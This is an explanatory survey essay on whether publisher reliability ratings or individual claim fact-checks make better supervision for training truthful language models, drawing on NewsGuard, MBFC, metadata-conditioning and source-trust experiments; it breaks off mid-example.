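# Rating sources versus rating claims as a basis for teaching language models truthfulness

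## What source ratings and claim ratings are

Language models learn from text that people have written, much of it from the web, and some of that text is false. A developer who wants a model to give true answers needs supervision, meaning any signal used in training to make the model prefer some texts or outputs over others. One possible signal is a source rating, a reliability score for a whole publisher, usually a web domain, that applies to everything it publishes. Another is a claim rating, a verdict on one statement by a human fact-checker or a program.

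Source ratings and claim ratings can differ when a good newspaper makes a mistake. Suppose that the waiting list for hospital treatment in England stands at seven million cases, and a newspaper with a near-perfect reliability score reports seven million patients. Some patients are waiting for more than one treatment, so the sentence is false. Full Fact (2025), a British fact-checking charity, has seen this confusion well over 50 times. A training pipeline that relies on source ratings treats the sentence as true because the newspaper's score applies to everything on its site. A fact-checker who compares the sentence with the official statistics can mark it false, but most sentences are never selected for checking.

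### Rating a publisher

The company NewsGuard employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100. Under NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, an analyst judges each site against nine criteria, drafts a written explanation, and asks the publisher for comment if the site seems likely to fail any criterion. Editors then review the result. Each criterion is pass-fail, so a site gets all of that criterion's points or none.

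| Criterion | Points | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| No significant level of false or badly misleading content | 22 | Content |
| Responsible gathering and presentation of information | 18 | Content |
| Effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 | Content |
| Clear separation of news and opinion | 12.5 | Content |
| No deceptive headlines | 10 | Content |
| Disclosure of ownership and financing | 7.5 | Transparency |
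| Clear labels on advertising | 7.5 | Transparency |
| Disclosure of who is in charge, with conflicts of interest | 5 | Transparency |
| Names of authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 | Transparency |

The last column follows *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022), which compared NewsGuard with a second rater and found that the two disagreed most about transparency. NewsGuard calls a site with 100 points "High Credibility", one with 75 to 99 "Generally Credible", one with 60 to 74 "Credible with Exceptions", and one below 60 unreliable. It used to give sites a green mark at 60 or above and a red mark below 60, until it began to show readers the exact score. NewsGuard explained the change in its *Note to Users*.

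A site can get full marks even if some of its sentences are false. It can pass even the 22-point criterion while sometimes publishing significant false claims, provided NewsGuard does not think they put visitors at significant risk. The newspaper would not lose a point for the seven million patients.

A quarter of NewsGuard's score has no direct connection with accuracy, and the rule for the 12.5 corrections points can penalize an accurate site. A site normally has to publish at least one correction a year to earn them, so an established site that published nothing false for a year would fail under a literal reading of the rule. NewsGuard concedes a similar problem with the points for naming authors, since a professional newsroom in a dangerous country loses 5 points if it withholds its reporters' names to protect them.

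A site that passes every test of its reporting but discloses nothing about itself and publishes no corrections scores 62.5. A site that fails the two heaviest criteria, on false content and on responsible reporting, but passes the other seven scores 60. Both are rated "Credible with Exceptions". The second case is probably rare, since a site that repeatedly leaves significant falsehoods standing should also lose the corrections points and fall to 47.5. Still, a training pipeline cannot distinguish these two kinds of failing from the score alone. The scoring also leaves room for gaming, which means raising a rating or a reward without becoming more truthful, as when a publisher gains points by spending an afternoon adding an ownership page.

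Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website whose ratings appear in hundreds of academic papers, builds its score differently. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology*, as updated in August 2026, a reviewer reads at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories and gives the outlet marks from 0 to 10 in four categories, where 0 is best. The factual-reporting score is a weighted average:

score = 0.40 × failed fact checks + 0.25 × sourcing + 0.25 × transparency + 0.10 × one-sidedness

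A score of 0 is "Very High", 0.1 to 1.9 is "High", 2.0 to 4.4 is "Mostly Factual" and 4.5 to 6.4 is "Mixed". Higher scores are "Low" or "Very Low". The first category is roughly a count of failed fact checks and confirmed cases of misinformation, each adding one mark, up to ten. Errors that the outlet has corrected do not count. The checks come mainly from outside fact-checkers over the past five years, so this source rating is partly based on claim ratings.

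Transparency again counts heavily. An outlet with no failed checks that hides its owner, funding, authors, location and purpose scores 2.5 ("Mostly Factual"), which is worse than the 1.6 ("High") given to an outlet with four uncorrected failed checks and perfect marks elsewhere. MBFC also publishes a separate credibility rating, which adds points for political balance, for traffic and for having existed for ten years. Under the published scoring, a centrist site with a "Mixed" factual record, a large audience and a long history gets 7 points, and "High Credibility" requires only 6.

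It is reasonable to rate sources on transparency, because a publisher that hides its owner may well be less careful with facts, and transparency is much easier to check than accuracy. If that is the reason for the rating, though, the score is a prediction about whether what the publisher prints is true, and it has to be tested against the accuracy of what the publisher prints.

### Rating a claim

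Human fact-checkers first choose which claims to check. Full Fact looks for claims that reach many people, are often repeated or could do harm, and it can go through only a tiny fraction of what appears each day. It cannot check opinions. According to Full Fact's *How we fact check*, the checker then works out what the speaker meant, including the assumption behind the words, because a correct figure can support a misleading point. The checker asks the claimant for a source, gathers evidence (from at least two sources where more than one exists), consults experts if necessary and writes a conclusion, which a second researcher reviews before publication.

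Full Fact ends its fact checks with a written conclusion. Other organisations place the claim on a scale. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, uses one that runs from True to False, with "Pants on Fire" for the most ridiculous falsehoods. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How does PolitiFact Georgia’s Truth-O-Meter work?* says that the research takes hours, days or longer, and that a panel of editors then debates the ruling. NewsGuard sells both kinds of rating. Its *FAQ* describes a machine-readable feed of individual false claims that the company offers alongside its scores for sites.

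An automatic verifier is a program, usually a language model with a search tool, that judges whether evidence supports a claim. In outline it works in three steps:

1. A model splits a long text into atomic claims, short statements of a single fact each. "Seven million patients are waiting for treatment in England" would be one.
2. The verifier searches for evidence on each claim.
3. It gives a verdict. In *Veri-R1* (2025), which trains a model for this job, the possible verdicts are SUPPORT, REFUTE and NOT ENOUGH INFO.

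The third verdict matters because some false claims are hard to refute. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) includes an answer that lists the "chromoflare device" among the great inventions of the 20th century. No such device exists, so a search is unlikely to find a page that refutes the claim. If the search finds no evidence either way, the developer has to decide whether to count the claim as false.

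Claim ratings are noisy too. For *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) collected 75 misinformation datasets and had eight experts review a sample of claims from 29 of them. The experts assessed only whether the words given were enough for anyone to judge the claim. At least half of the claims failed this test without a search, and in most of the datasets more than a quarter failed even with one. The paper gives the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator, a detail that can be lost when a claim is taken out of its article.

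### From span to publisher

Annotators can label a claim, an article or a publisher, the three levels that Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) distinguish in *Yesterday's News*. In some work on language models, annotators also label spans within a claim, meaning the exact words that are wrong. In *HalluScore* (2026), a test of models' answers to questions, annotators write out the false span when an otherwise acceptable answer contains one.

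| Level | Label in the waiting-list example | What the label costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span | "patients" is wrong | A full check, plus marking the words | Least of the four |
| Claim | The sentence is false | Hours or days by hand, far less by program | Which words are wrong; the context |
| Article | Perhaps "accurate", if the rest is right | One judgement for many claims | A single falsehood among true statements |
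| Publisher | Reliable | One judgement for thousands of articles | Any difference between articles |

An article-level label is a judgement of one article's accuracy, made by checking the claims in it. Because checking takes a lot of work, researchers often give each article its publisher's score instead. This score is a weak label, meaning one that is easier to produce than a checked label but more prone to error. Verhoeven and colleagues used MBFC ratings of 488 publishers to label 4.2 million articles, or about 8,600 articles per rating. They acknowledge that unreliable publishers also publish accurate articles, sometimes to look trustworthy, and their method assumes only that an article from a reliable publisher is more likely to be factual. They used the labels to train classifiers that sort news articles, not language models that answer questions.

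Researchers also apply source ratings to individual messages. *The Tag is the Signal* (2026) gives a Telegram message the MBFC rating of the site it links to, or the worst rating if it links to several sites. A message that links to a conspiracy site to mock it would get that site's rating. In the other direction, *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) tries to predict the credibility of 300 domains from 25,141 articles they published.

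### Where a rating can enter a model's life

**Pretraining text.** Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can use source ratings to choose which sites to include, or they can keep the text and tag it. By default, models see documents with no indication of where they come from and have to infer the source from style, as *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out.

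In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put the domain name in front of each document ("URL: en.wikipedia.org") for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinarily trained one while using 33% less data. The finished model answered 60.9% of the questions on a common-sense test correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content.

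The tag named a source without rating it, so this result does not show that the model learned whom to trust. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also helped, and the experiments with scrambled addresses suggest that the tags work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed tags in front of the text sped up training while coarse ones made no noticeable difference, which is a reason for caution about simple ratings. Both papers measured general performance far more than truthfulness.

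A more relevant, older experiment tested whether models internalise what a reliable source said, that is, treat a statement seen in training as true when they answer later questions. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned models on contradictory descriptions of chatbots from two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. Other training examples named no source but agreed with TechNews 75%, 90% or 100% of the time, depending on the run. The models learned from this pattern of agreement to give TechNews's answers, without being told which source was better.

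**Rewards in fine-tuning.** After pretraining, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes higher-reward answers more likely. Claim ratings suit this stage because the model's answers are new text with no publisher to rate. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a method that splits each answer into atomic claims, checks them against retrieved evidence and bases the reward on the share that the evidence supports, with additions for detail and relevance.

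Many systems search for documents before they answer, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. In these systems, a source rating can change which documents the model sees, or it can appear beside a piece of evidence as a trust label such as HIGH or LOW. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a reliability weight for its type of source. On a collection of 120 health documents, the precision of the top five results rose from 0.48 to 0.72. The test was small and assumed that the system could recognise bad sources from their metadata.

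*MIRAGE* (2026) gives less weight to the publisher's reputation. Its domain weights range from 0.20 to 0.90 but are halved when it scores a claim, so the best domain adds at most 0.35 more than the worst. The first independent source that agrees with a claim adds about 0.69, which is more than any difference in reputation can add.

Ratings can also be used to evaluate models. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) asked models to classify 7,715 news sites as reliable or unreliable and compared the results with NewsGuard's labels. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested separately whether models tell true claims from false ones and whether they give more weight to reliable sources. Bigger and newer models did better on the first test but not the second. When the models rated the sources directly, their scores correlated moderately with the published ratings (0.41),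 but how much their judgments shifted was almost uncorrelated with those ratings (0.089).

### Truthfulness and faithfulness

Truthfulness is agreement with the world, while faithfulness is agreement with a given text, such as a document in the prompt. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses questions about the Olympics to show that a model can have either without the other. If a document says the 2024 Summer Games took place on Mars, and a model is asked where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is true but unfaithful. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 was asked at the end of 2024, with no document, where the latest Summer Games were, "Tokyo" was false even though it agreed with everything the model had read.

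Researchers use the term "hallucination" differently. Bang and colleagues reserve it for text that conflicts with the training data or the prompt, and treat factual error as a separate problem. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) counts factual errors as one type of hallucination and unfaithful output as another. The distinction matters in practice because anyone with the document can check faithfulness, but checking truthfulness requires an authority outside the model, which Bang and colleagues note can be hard to define and sometimes controversial.

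Both kinds of rating can reward faithfulness to a text even when the text is wrong. A model that learns to repeat highly rated newspapers will also repeat their claim about seven million patients. An automatic verifier compares a claim with whatever its search returns, so it measures faithfulness to that evidence. It will label the claim about seven million patients REFUTE if the search returns the official statistics, but SUPPORT if the search returns the newspaper's own article.

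## The case for rating sources

A newspaper that publishes 100 articles a day, with 20 checkable statements in each, makes 2,000 such statements a day, or 730,000 a year. Fact-checkers would have to check all of them to keep up with the paper, and a single ruling can take days. An analyst who rates the paper reads a sample of its work and gives it one score.

The main argument for rating sources is that it takes less labour than rating claims. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) make this argument for social media research in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. Fact-checkers cannot keep up with social media, so researchers often judge a post by the quality of the site it links to. The same reasoning applies to pretraining text, since there is far too much of it to check by hand.

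Rating sources is a shortcut that works only if journalistic standards differ systematically from site to site. If Reuters, an international news agency, is generally more accurate than Infowars, an American site that publishes conspiracy theories, then a sentence's source is evidence about whether the sentence is true.

A source can also be rated before it publishes a particular story. If a site with a long record of inventing health stories announces a cancer cure tonight, fact-checkers probably won't have looked at the claim by tomorrow, but a developer who collects the page can already use the site's rating to leave it out or give it less weight. Claim ratings are weakest on the newest text in a training set, because fact-checkers have had the least time to work on it. New publishers appear much more slowly than new claims, so a list of rated publishers stays useful longer than a list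 of checked claims.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a single score treats everything on a site as equally good, which they say is rarely and perhaps never the case. Low-quality sites often reprint articles from agencies such as the Associated Press, and those articles are just as accurate there. The researchers accept some loss of precision in exchange for a method that people can carry out.

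The argument's remaining premise is that expert raters largely agree with one another. Otherwise, a developer's choice of rater would determine what the model learned to treat as true.

### How far raters agree

Lin and colleagues compared six sets of ratings, which together covered 11,520 domains. NewsGuard and MBFC each supplied one. A third came from Ad Fontes Media, where at least three analysts with differing political views score each article. The fourth came from an earlier study that asked eight professional fact-checkers how much they trusted each of 60 sites. The last two reuse existing ratings. Lasser and colleagues combined published lists of problematic sites, and the Iffy index lists sites that MBFC rates low in credibility.

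| Rater | Sites rated | What the rating covers |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 | Nine criteria of credibility and transparency |
| Lasser and colleagues | 4,767 | Accuracy and transparency |
| MBFC | 3,216 | Factual reporting and bias |
| Iffy index | 1,388 | Low credibility only |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 | Reliability and bias |
| Eight fact-checkers | 60 | Trust |

Each pair of raters had rated some of the same sites. NewsGuard, for example, had rated 1,691 of MBFC's sites and 44 of the fact-checkers' 60. On these shared sites, the correlation between two raters' scores ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would mean that the scores rose and fell together exactly. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two sets of scores have in common, which was about 74% for the most correlated pair and about 10% for the least correlated.

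The individual scores show what kind of agreement this is. All of them are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Site | NewsGuard | MBFC | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Lasser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Every rater puts the New York Times above Fox News and Fox News above Breitbart, an American right-wing site. The raters agree less on how far apart the sites are. NewsGuard puts the Chicago Tribune far ahead of Fox News, while the fact-checkers trust the Tribune only slightly more. Common Dreams, a left-wing site, gets 0.75 from MBFC and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

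These gaps matter to a developer who wants to drop every site below some threshold. NewsGuard's threshold, 0.60 on this scale, would exclude 80% of the sites that the fact-checkers rated and 29% of those that Ad Fontes rated. Part of that difference comes from the choice of sites, because two-thirds of the fact-checkers' 60 sites were hyperpartisan or published fake news.

Lin and colleagues then combined the ratings into one list, in three steps:

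1. They put every score on the scale from 0 to 1. Three of the raters had scored more than one quality, so the six raters yielded 16 columns of scores.
2. They filled in the missing scores, a step called imputation. A machine learning program predicted each missing score from the scores that other raters had given, and repeated the process until the table was full.
3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns that captures the most variation between sites. That combination became the site's overall score.

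The combined score accounts for 68.21% of the variation in the 16 columns. It ranges from 1.00 for Reuters to 0.00 for Natural News, a site that promotes alternative medicine, with the New York Times at 0.86 and Fox News at 0.53. The published version leaves out NewsGuard's scores because the company does not allow others to publish them, but including them gave very similar results.

The list is useful, but its 68% overstates the agreement among raters. Some of the 16 columns are the average, or the lower, of two other columns from the same rater, so they were bound to correlate. Most of the scores in the table are also predictions. Excluding Iffy, the raters supplied about 16,500 scores, or 29% of the 57,600 there would be if each had scored all 11,520 sites once. The researchers completed the table several times with different settings and kept the version in which the raters agreed most.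 They tested the method by hiding data and recovering it, and it did fairly well, but the original correlations are still the best evidence of agreement.

The combined score also measures more than accuracy. Several columns measure freedom from political bias, so an accurate but partisan site scores lower. The Iffy column counts any site missing from the index as reliable. The conspiracy site whatdoesitmean.com scores 0.00 with the fact-checkers and Lasser and colleagues, but gets a perfect 1.00 in the Iffy column because it is not in the index. A training pipeline that treats every unrated site as reliable would make the same mistake.

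Agreement among raters shows that they are consistent, but not that they are accurate. Lin and colleagues suggest that the differences between sites may be real, since raters with different criteria arrive at similar rankings. This is reasonable, but the raters are not fully independent. Iffy takes its list from MBFC, and MBFC takes many of its failed fact checks from outside fact-checkers. All six may also be influenced by a site's reputation, which is close to what the eight fact-checkers were asked about. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining the ratings cannot remove a bias that all the raters share.

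Correlations between raters also depend on how much the sites differ in quality. Raters easily agree that Reuters is better than Natural News, so a list with many such contrasts will produce high correlations even if raters cannot tell which of two good newspapers makes fewer mistakes. Comparing publishers' scores with article-level labels tests accuracy directly, and the agreement between them is low.

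Raters outside this circle also agree less. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they repeatedly discuss. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues, 2024) found that the Iffy index matches this list only loosely. The editors are deciding what an encyclopedia should cite, which may explain some of the difference.

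### Scores for sites and pages that nobody has rated

Even 11,520 domains are a small part of the web, and English-language news dominates most of these lists. Predicting ratings is one way to cover more sites. D'Ignazi and colleagues trained a classifier, which is not a language model, to sort sites into reliable and unreliable based on how Wikipedia's editors treat them, without using any information about what the sites publish. The most useful clues include how long a citation survives in an article and whether the person who removes it is a registered editor.

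In English articles on climate change, the classifier caught 83% of the unreliable sites. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed sites and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.80 for English and other languages with many active editors, and 0.65 for languages with fewer, where source ratings are scarcest.

A different approach is to score the text itself. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a language model with about a billion parameters to read an article and give it a reliability score from 0.1 to 1.0. They started from source ratings, which they combined like this:

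base score = 0.40 × MBFC + 0.35 × Ad Fontes + 0.25 × NewsGuard

Most of the texts scored between 0.8 and 1.0, so the team needed examples with lower scores. They damaged copies of the texts in eight ways and multiplied the base score by the share of the original information that three language models estimated a reader could still recover. For example, if an article has a base score of 0.90, a copy with words swapped for their opposites keeps 40% of the information and scores 0.36. A copy with some words repeated keeps 95% and scores 0.86.

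The trained model's scores accounted for 78% of the variation in these labels. Chandra and colleagues tested the model on publishers that were absent from the training data, so it could not succeed by memorising which publishers score well. A tool like this would be useful in training because it could score a language model's answers, which have no publisher.

It is less clear that the model has learned to recognise reliable text. Nobody checked whether the articles were true, so a sentence gets its site's score whether it is true or false. Damaging a text can make it more accurate while lowering its label, for example by changing the false statement "the vaccine is dangerous" to "the vaccine is not dangerous". Since the undamaged texts mostly had similar scores, the model may have done well largely by noticing garbled writing, which would not help it detect fluent falsehoods.

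### Learning which source to trust

The simplest use of a source rating is to remove low-rated sites from the training text, which works whether or not the model understands anything about sources. But it also discards whatever is true on those sites. The alternative is to keep the text, label it, and hope that the model learns less from the unreliable part. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest test of whether labels can have this effect during training.

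The experiment used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and 4,000 famous people. It went as follows:

1. The researchers wrote six questions about each person, on matters such as nationality and occupation. In most of the questions they replaced the person's name with a random string, or alias. Cleopatra might become "xyz".
2. They wrote definitions that link an alias to a name. Each one began with a tag, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is the tag. One tag stood for a reliable source and another for an unreliable one. Both were random strings, so the model could not know from pretraining what they meant.
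3. In the first stage of training, the model saw definitions together with questions and answers. The reliable tag's definitions always fitted the answers: if a definition said that xyz was Cleopatra, then xyz was a queen. The unreliable tag's definitions never did. One might say that abc was Socrates when the answers about abc described somebody else.
4. In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new aliases and no questions. Some had the reliable tag and some the unreliable one, but this time all of them were correct.
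5. The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases.

The model answered more accurately about aliases it had met with the reliable tag, although the two groups differed only in the tag. The effect was small but held up over 20 runs with different random strings. The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well during training, so the difference lay in how much it used the definitions afterwards, not in how well it had memorised them.

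Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning is learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because ordinary training produced it without a special algorithm. The model learned to favour one tag in the first stage and kept doing so in the second, even though the second stage contained no questions and the preference brought no benefit there.

Real sources are sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so the team varied how dependable the tags were in the first stage. When the reliable and unreliable tags were both right half the time, they carried no information and had no effect on the model. The preference grew as the tags became more dependable.

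At 95%, the model internalised the reliable source's false definitions more than the unreliable source's true ones. The source tag outweighed questions and answers about the same aliases in the training data, which contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones. In the waiting-list example, a model that had learned to rely on the newspaper might absorb its sentence about seven million patients more readily than a correct sentence from a disreputable site.

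Several of the other results suggest that tags are an imprecise tool. In the first stage, the model internalised the unreliable definitions to some extent, and they made its answers slightly worse than having no definition. In the second stage, the team tried a tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the new tag than with the reliable one, which the team could not explain. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one. When the team ran both stages together, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

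The effect became noticeable at about a billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. It also appeared in three other families of language model. However, it depended on word order. On the direct question about names, it appeared only when the name came last in the definition. It also weakened as the researchers processed more examples in each training step, although the model's overall performance also got worse.

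A smaller experiment by the same team bears on whether models discount statements marked as false in plain English. The researchers skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with the words "is" and "is not", which the model already knew from pretraining. After training, the model was better at naming the person behind an "is" alias than one behind an "is not" alias. But the "is" statements gave no advantage on questions about the person's life, such as which country they lived in.

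Experiment 2 of *Taken out of context* identified sources by name instead of by random tags. TechNews and BusinessNews gave conflicting reports on 60 invented chatbots, and 40 of these chatbots also had a description with no source. The researchers then asked GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) about the other 20.

| How often the unsourced descriptions agreed with TechNews | How often the model gave TechNews's answer (standard deviation over five runs) |
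|---|---|
| 100% | 98% (2) |
| 90% | 100% (0) |
| 75% | 92% (6) |
| 50% | 60% (7) |

In the third row, TechNews was right about three chatbots in four, yet the model gave TechNews's answer more than nine times in ten. This is the best policy if you know only the source, since always backing the better source makes you right 75% of the time. But the model also repeated nearly all of TechNews's errors, because it had learned to favor TechNews and had no way to detect when TechNews was wrong.

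The test only required the model to recall what a chatbot was supposed to do. In further runs, the team asked it to behave like the chatbot the more reliable source described, and the early results were inconclusive.

Both experiments used small, artificial datasets and models that are now old. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say the work has yet to be repeated on real training data. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* found that models' judgments tracked published source ratings only weakly, which is some reason to doubt that ordinary training has the same effect.

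These experiments also differ from source ratings in that no one told the models which source was reliable. The models inferred it from agreement with the rest of the training data, so "reliable" meant only that. A label such as HIGH would get its meaning in the same way, unless the model had already learned what it meant. If most of the text about a subject repeats a popular myth, a site that repeats it will look more reliable than one that corrects it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise this risk, with conspiracy theories as an example. A rating from outside the data could help most in such cases, but neither experiment tested this.

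### Source names in pretraining

The web-address experiments by Gao and colleagues are closer to how developers train real models. The saving in data they reported is based on an average over ten tests. One was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA score rose from 35.2 to 38.5 with addresses.

This is the paper's most direct evidence about truthfulness, and it is weak. An ordinary model trained on 50% more text also scored 37.8, as did one trained on text selected by a quality filter. Most of the gain may therefore come from the model being better in general. The team also trained each model only once and used at most 1,000 questions per test, so chance could account for some of a three-point difference.

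When the researchers scrambled the addresses, "en.wikipedia.org" became something like "7dsjuj3a-olp0" on every page from that site. The average score was 56.7, the same as with real addresses, while with no addresses it was 55.7. With short descriptions of each page's topic instead, such as "technology leader biography", it was 56.6.

The paper offers two explanations for why it helps a model to know which texts belong together. The model may identify which groups of text are worth learning from and concentrate on them, or it may just organise what it reads better, without distinguishing the groups by quality. If the first explanation is right, addresses act as a kind of source rating that the model works out for itself. If the second is right, the results have little to do with reliability. The paper does not establish which is correct.

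When the researchers kept the addresses of only the most common 2% of sites, which supplied 65% of the texts, and marked all other texts "unknown", the model lost some of the benefit. This result is relevant to lists of rated publishers, which also cover well-known sites and omit the rest.

Two papers have tested numerical scores, which is the form a rating takes. In one of them, *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages. They put the page's full address, a quality score, or both in front of the text. The score was a whole number rating how educational the page was. They tested the models with no worked examples in the prompt and with five.

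| In front of the text | Average score, no examples | Average score, five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |

The address helped only when the prompt contained examples, and the quality score did not help at all. Adding the score to the address removed the address's benefit. Fan and colleagues also tried to reproduce the original result with Gao and colleagues' procedure, and found no improvement over ordinary training. They suggest that differences in the data, models or tests may be responsible.

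The scores may have failed because they were too crude. The training set contained only pages that scored 3 or more, which left three possible values. In *Beyond URLs*, some of the same researchers multiplied the unrounded score by ten, so that a page might get 37 where it used to get 4. With these finer scores, the model needed only 60 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, as it did with addresses. Using the finer scores and addresses together gave no lasting advantage over ordinary training.

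On this evidence, a developer who wants to put NewsGuard scores in front of pretraining text should use the exact number rather than a label such as "Generally Credible". But these experiments scored each page separately for how educational it was, while a publisher's NewsGuard score is the same for every page on its site. None of these papers tested whether a score for accuracy made a model more accurate.

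In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions under which labels make a model worse. They trained small models on strings of symbols generated from artificial grammars. Each string followed one of 32 combinations of rules, and half the strings had a label in front that identified the combination. The researchers then gave the models the beginnings of new strings, without labels, and checked whether the models completed them correctly.

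When prompted with five symbols and no label, a model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, while a model trained with full labels never succeeded. With 25 symbols, both succeeded about 82% of the time. The model trained with full labels had come to depend on them, so without one it needed a longer prompt to infer which rules applied. A model trained with three of the label's five parts did almost as badly as the fully labelled model when given five symbols, but with ten it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 83% for the model trained without labels.

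This may be why Fan and colleagues saw a benefit only with longer prompts. It matters for truthfulness because people often ask a chatbot a single short question that gives no hint of what kind of source should answer it. The usual remedy is to finish training on text without labels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a model that saw addresses throughout training averaged 50.3 when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model, and a final phase of training on unlabelled text corrected this. Another risk of relying on addresses is that a page can imitate a trusted site's address.

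In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) tested why a source label might help a model learn facts. They used invented biographies, which gave details such as a person's birth date, university and employer, and measured how much of this information a model could store per parameter. Then they diluted the useful biographies with junk, so that seven-eighths of the training text was biographies from a pool of 100 million other people.

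When each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the junk cut the amount the model stored by a factor of 20. The researchers then put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, which reduced the loss to a factor of two. When each fact appeared 300 times, the model trained with the token stored as much as a model trained without junk on 100 appearances of each fact. The model trained without the token stored only a third as much. The researchers had not told the model what the token meant. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that developers should add domain names to all pretraining text, because a model can learn on its own which domains are rich in knowledge.

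That conclusion is about knowledge in a narrow sense. The junk biographies were no less true than the useful ones, since all of them were invented. They were junk because each person appeared less than once on average, too rarely for the model to learn about them. When the researchers instead made the junk repetitive by limiting it to 1,000 people, it did no harm and the model needed no token.

The token marked text whose facts appeared often. That includes Wikipedia, but also a conspiracy site that repeats the same false stories every week. A model that sees only the site's name might treat the conspiracy site as worth learning from.

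At least one developer already puts source names into pretraining. The technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), on an open model, describes a line in front of each training text that gives the type of content, the language, the domain and the source. At first the model learns to predict this line along with the text. Later its training objective covers the text alone:

loss = −Σ log P(xₜ | M, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

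Here M is the line of labels and xₜ is the next token, so the model doesn't have to predict the labels but has to use them to predict the text that follows. The stated purpose is faster and more efficient training. The labels identify the source but do not rate its reliability, so a conspiracy site gets the same kind of label as a news agency.

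## The case for rating claims

Only statements can be true or false, while a publisher can be careful or careless, so people who favour claim ratings conclude that supervision should attach to individual statements. A source rating can teach a model that a newspaper is usually right, but not that the figure of seven million patients was a mistake.

The argument is stronger for text that a model writes itself, because an answer has no publisher to rate. Training a model on good sources does not guarantee accurate answers either, since models add errors of their own. *GauntletScore* (2026) gives figures from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, which tests how well models summarise a document in the prompt. In late October 2026, the latest models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic still had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a lower rate than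 all four, at 5.6%.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that models may hallucinate more after fine-tuning on facts they did not know. Articles from highly rated newspapers contain many such facts, so a model fine-tuned on them may learn to state details whether or not it knows them. Rating the claims in the model's own answers can reward it for stating what it knows and leaving out the rest.

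This still leaves the question of how much text to rate at once. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. If a rater requires every fact to be right, an answer that is two-thirds correct and one that is a tenth correct both score zero. A "partly supported" label avoids this, but raters disagree about when to use it. Min and colleagues therefore rated atomic claims.

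### One biography, claim by claim

Suppose someone asks a model about Ada Brennick, an invented engineer, and the model answers: "Ada Brennick was an Irish engineer, born in Cork in 1912. She designed the Ballyroe footbridge, which opened in 1951, and taught at University College Dublin. She was a true pioneer."

An automatic checker first splits an answer into atomic claims, replacing pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone. Some checkers, such as VeriScore, skip sentences that no evidence could settle. The checker then searches the web and judges each remaining claim.

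| Atomic claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Brennick was Irish | An obituary agrees | Supported |
| Ada Brennick was an engineer | The obituary agrees | Supported |
| Ada Brennick was born in Cork | The obituary agrees | Supported |
| Ada Brennick was born in 1912 | The obituary gives 1921 | Not supported |
| Ada Brennick designed the Ballyroe footbridge | A council web page agrees | Supported |
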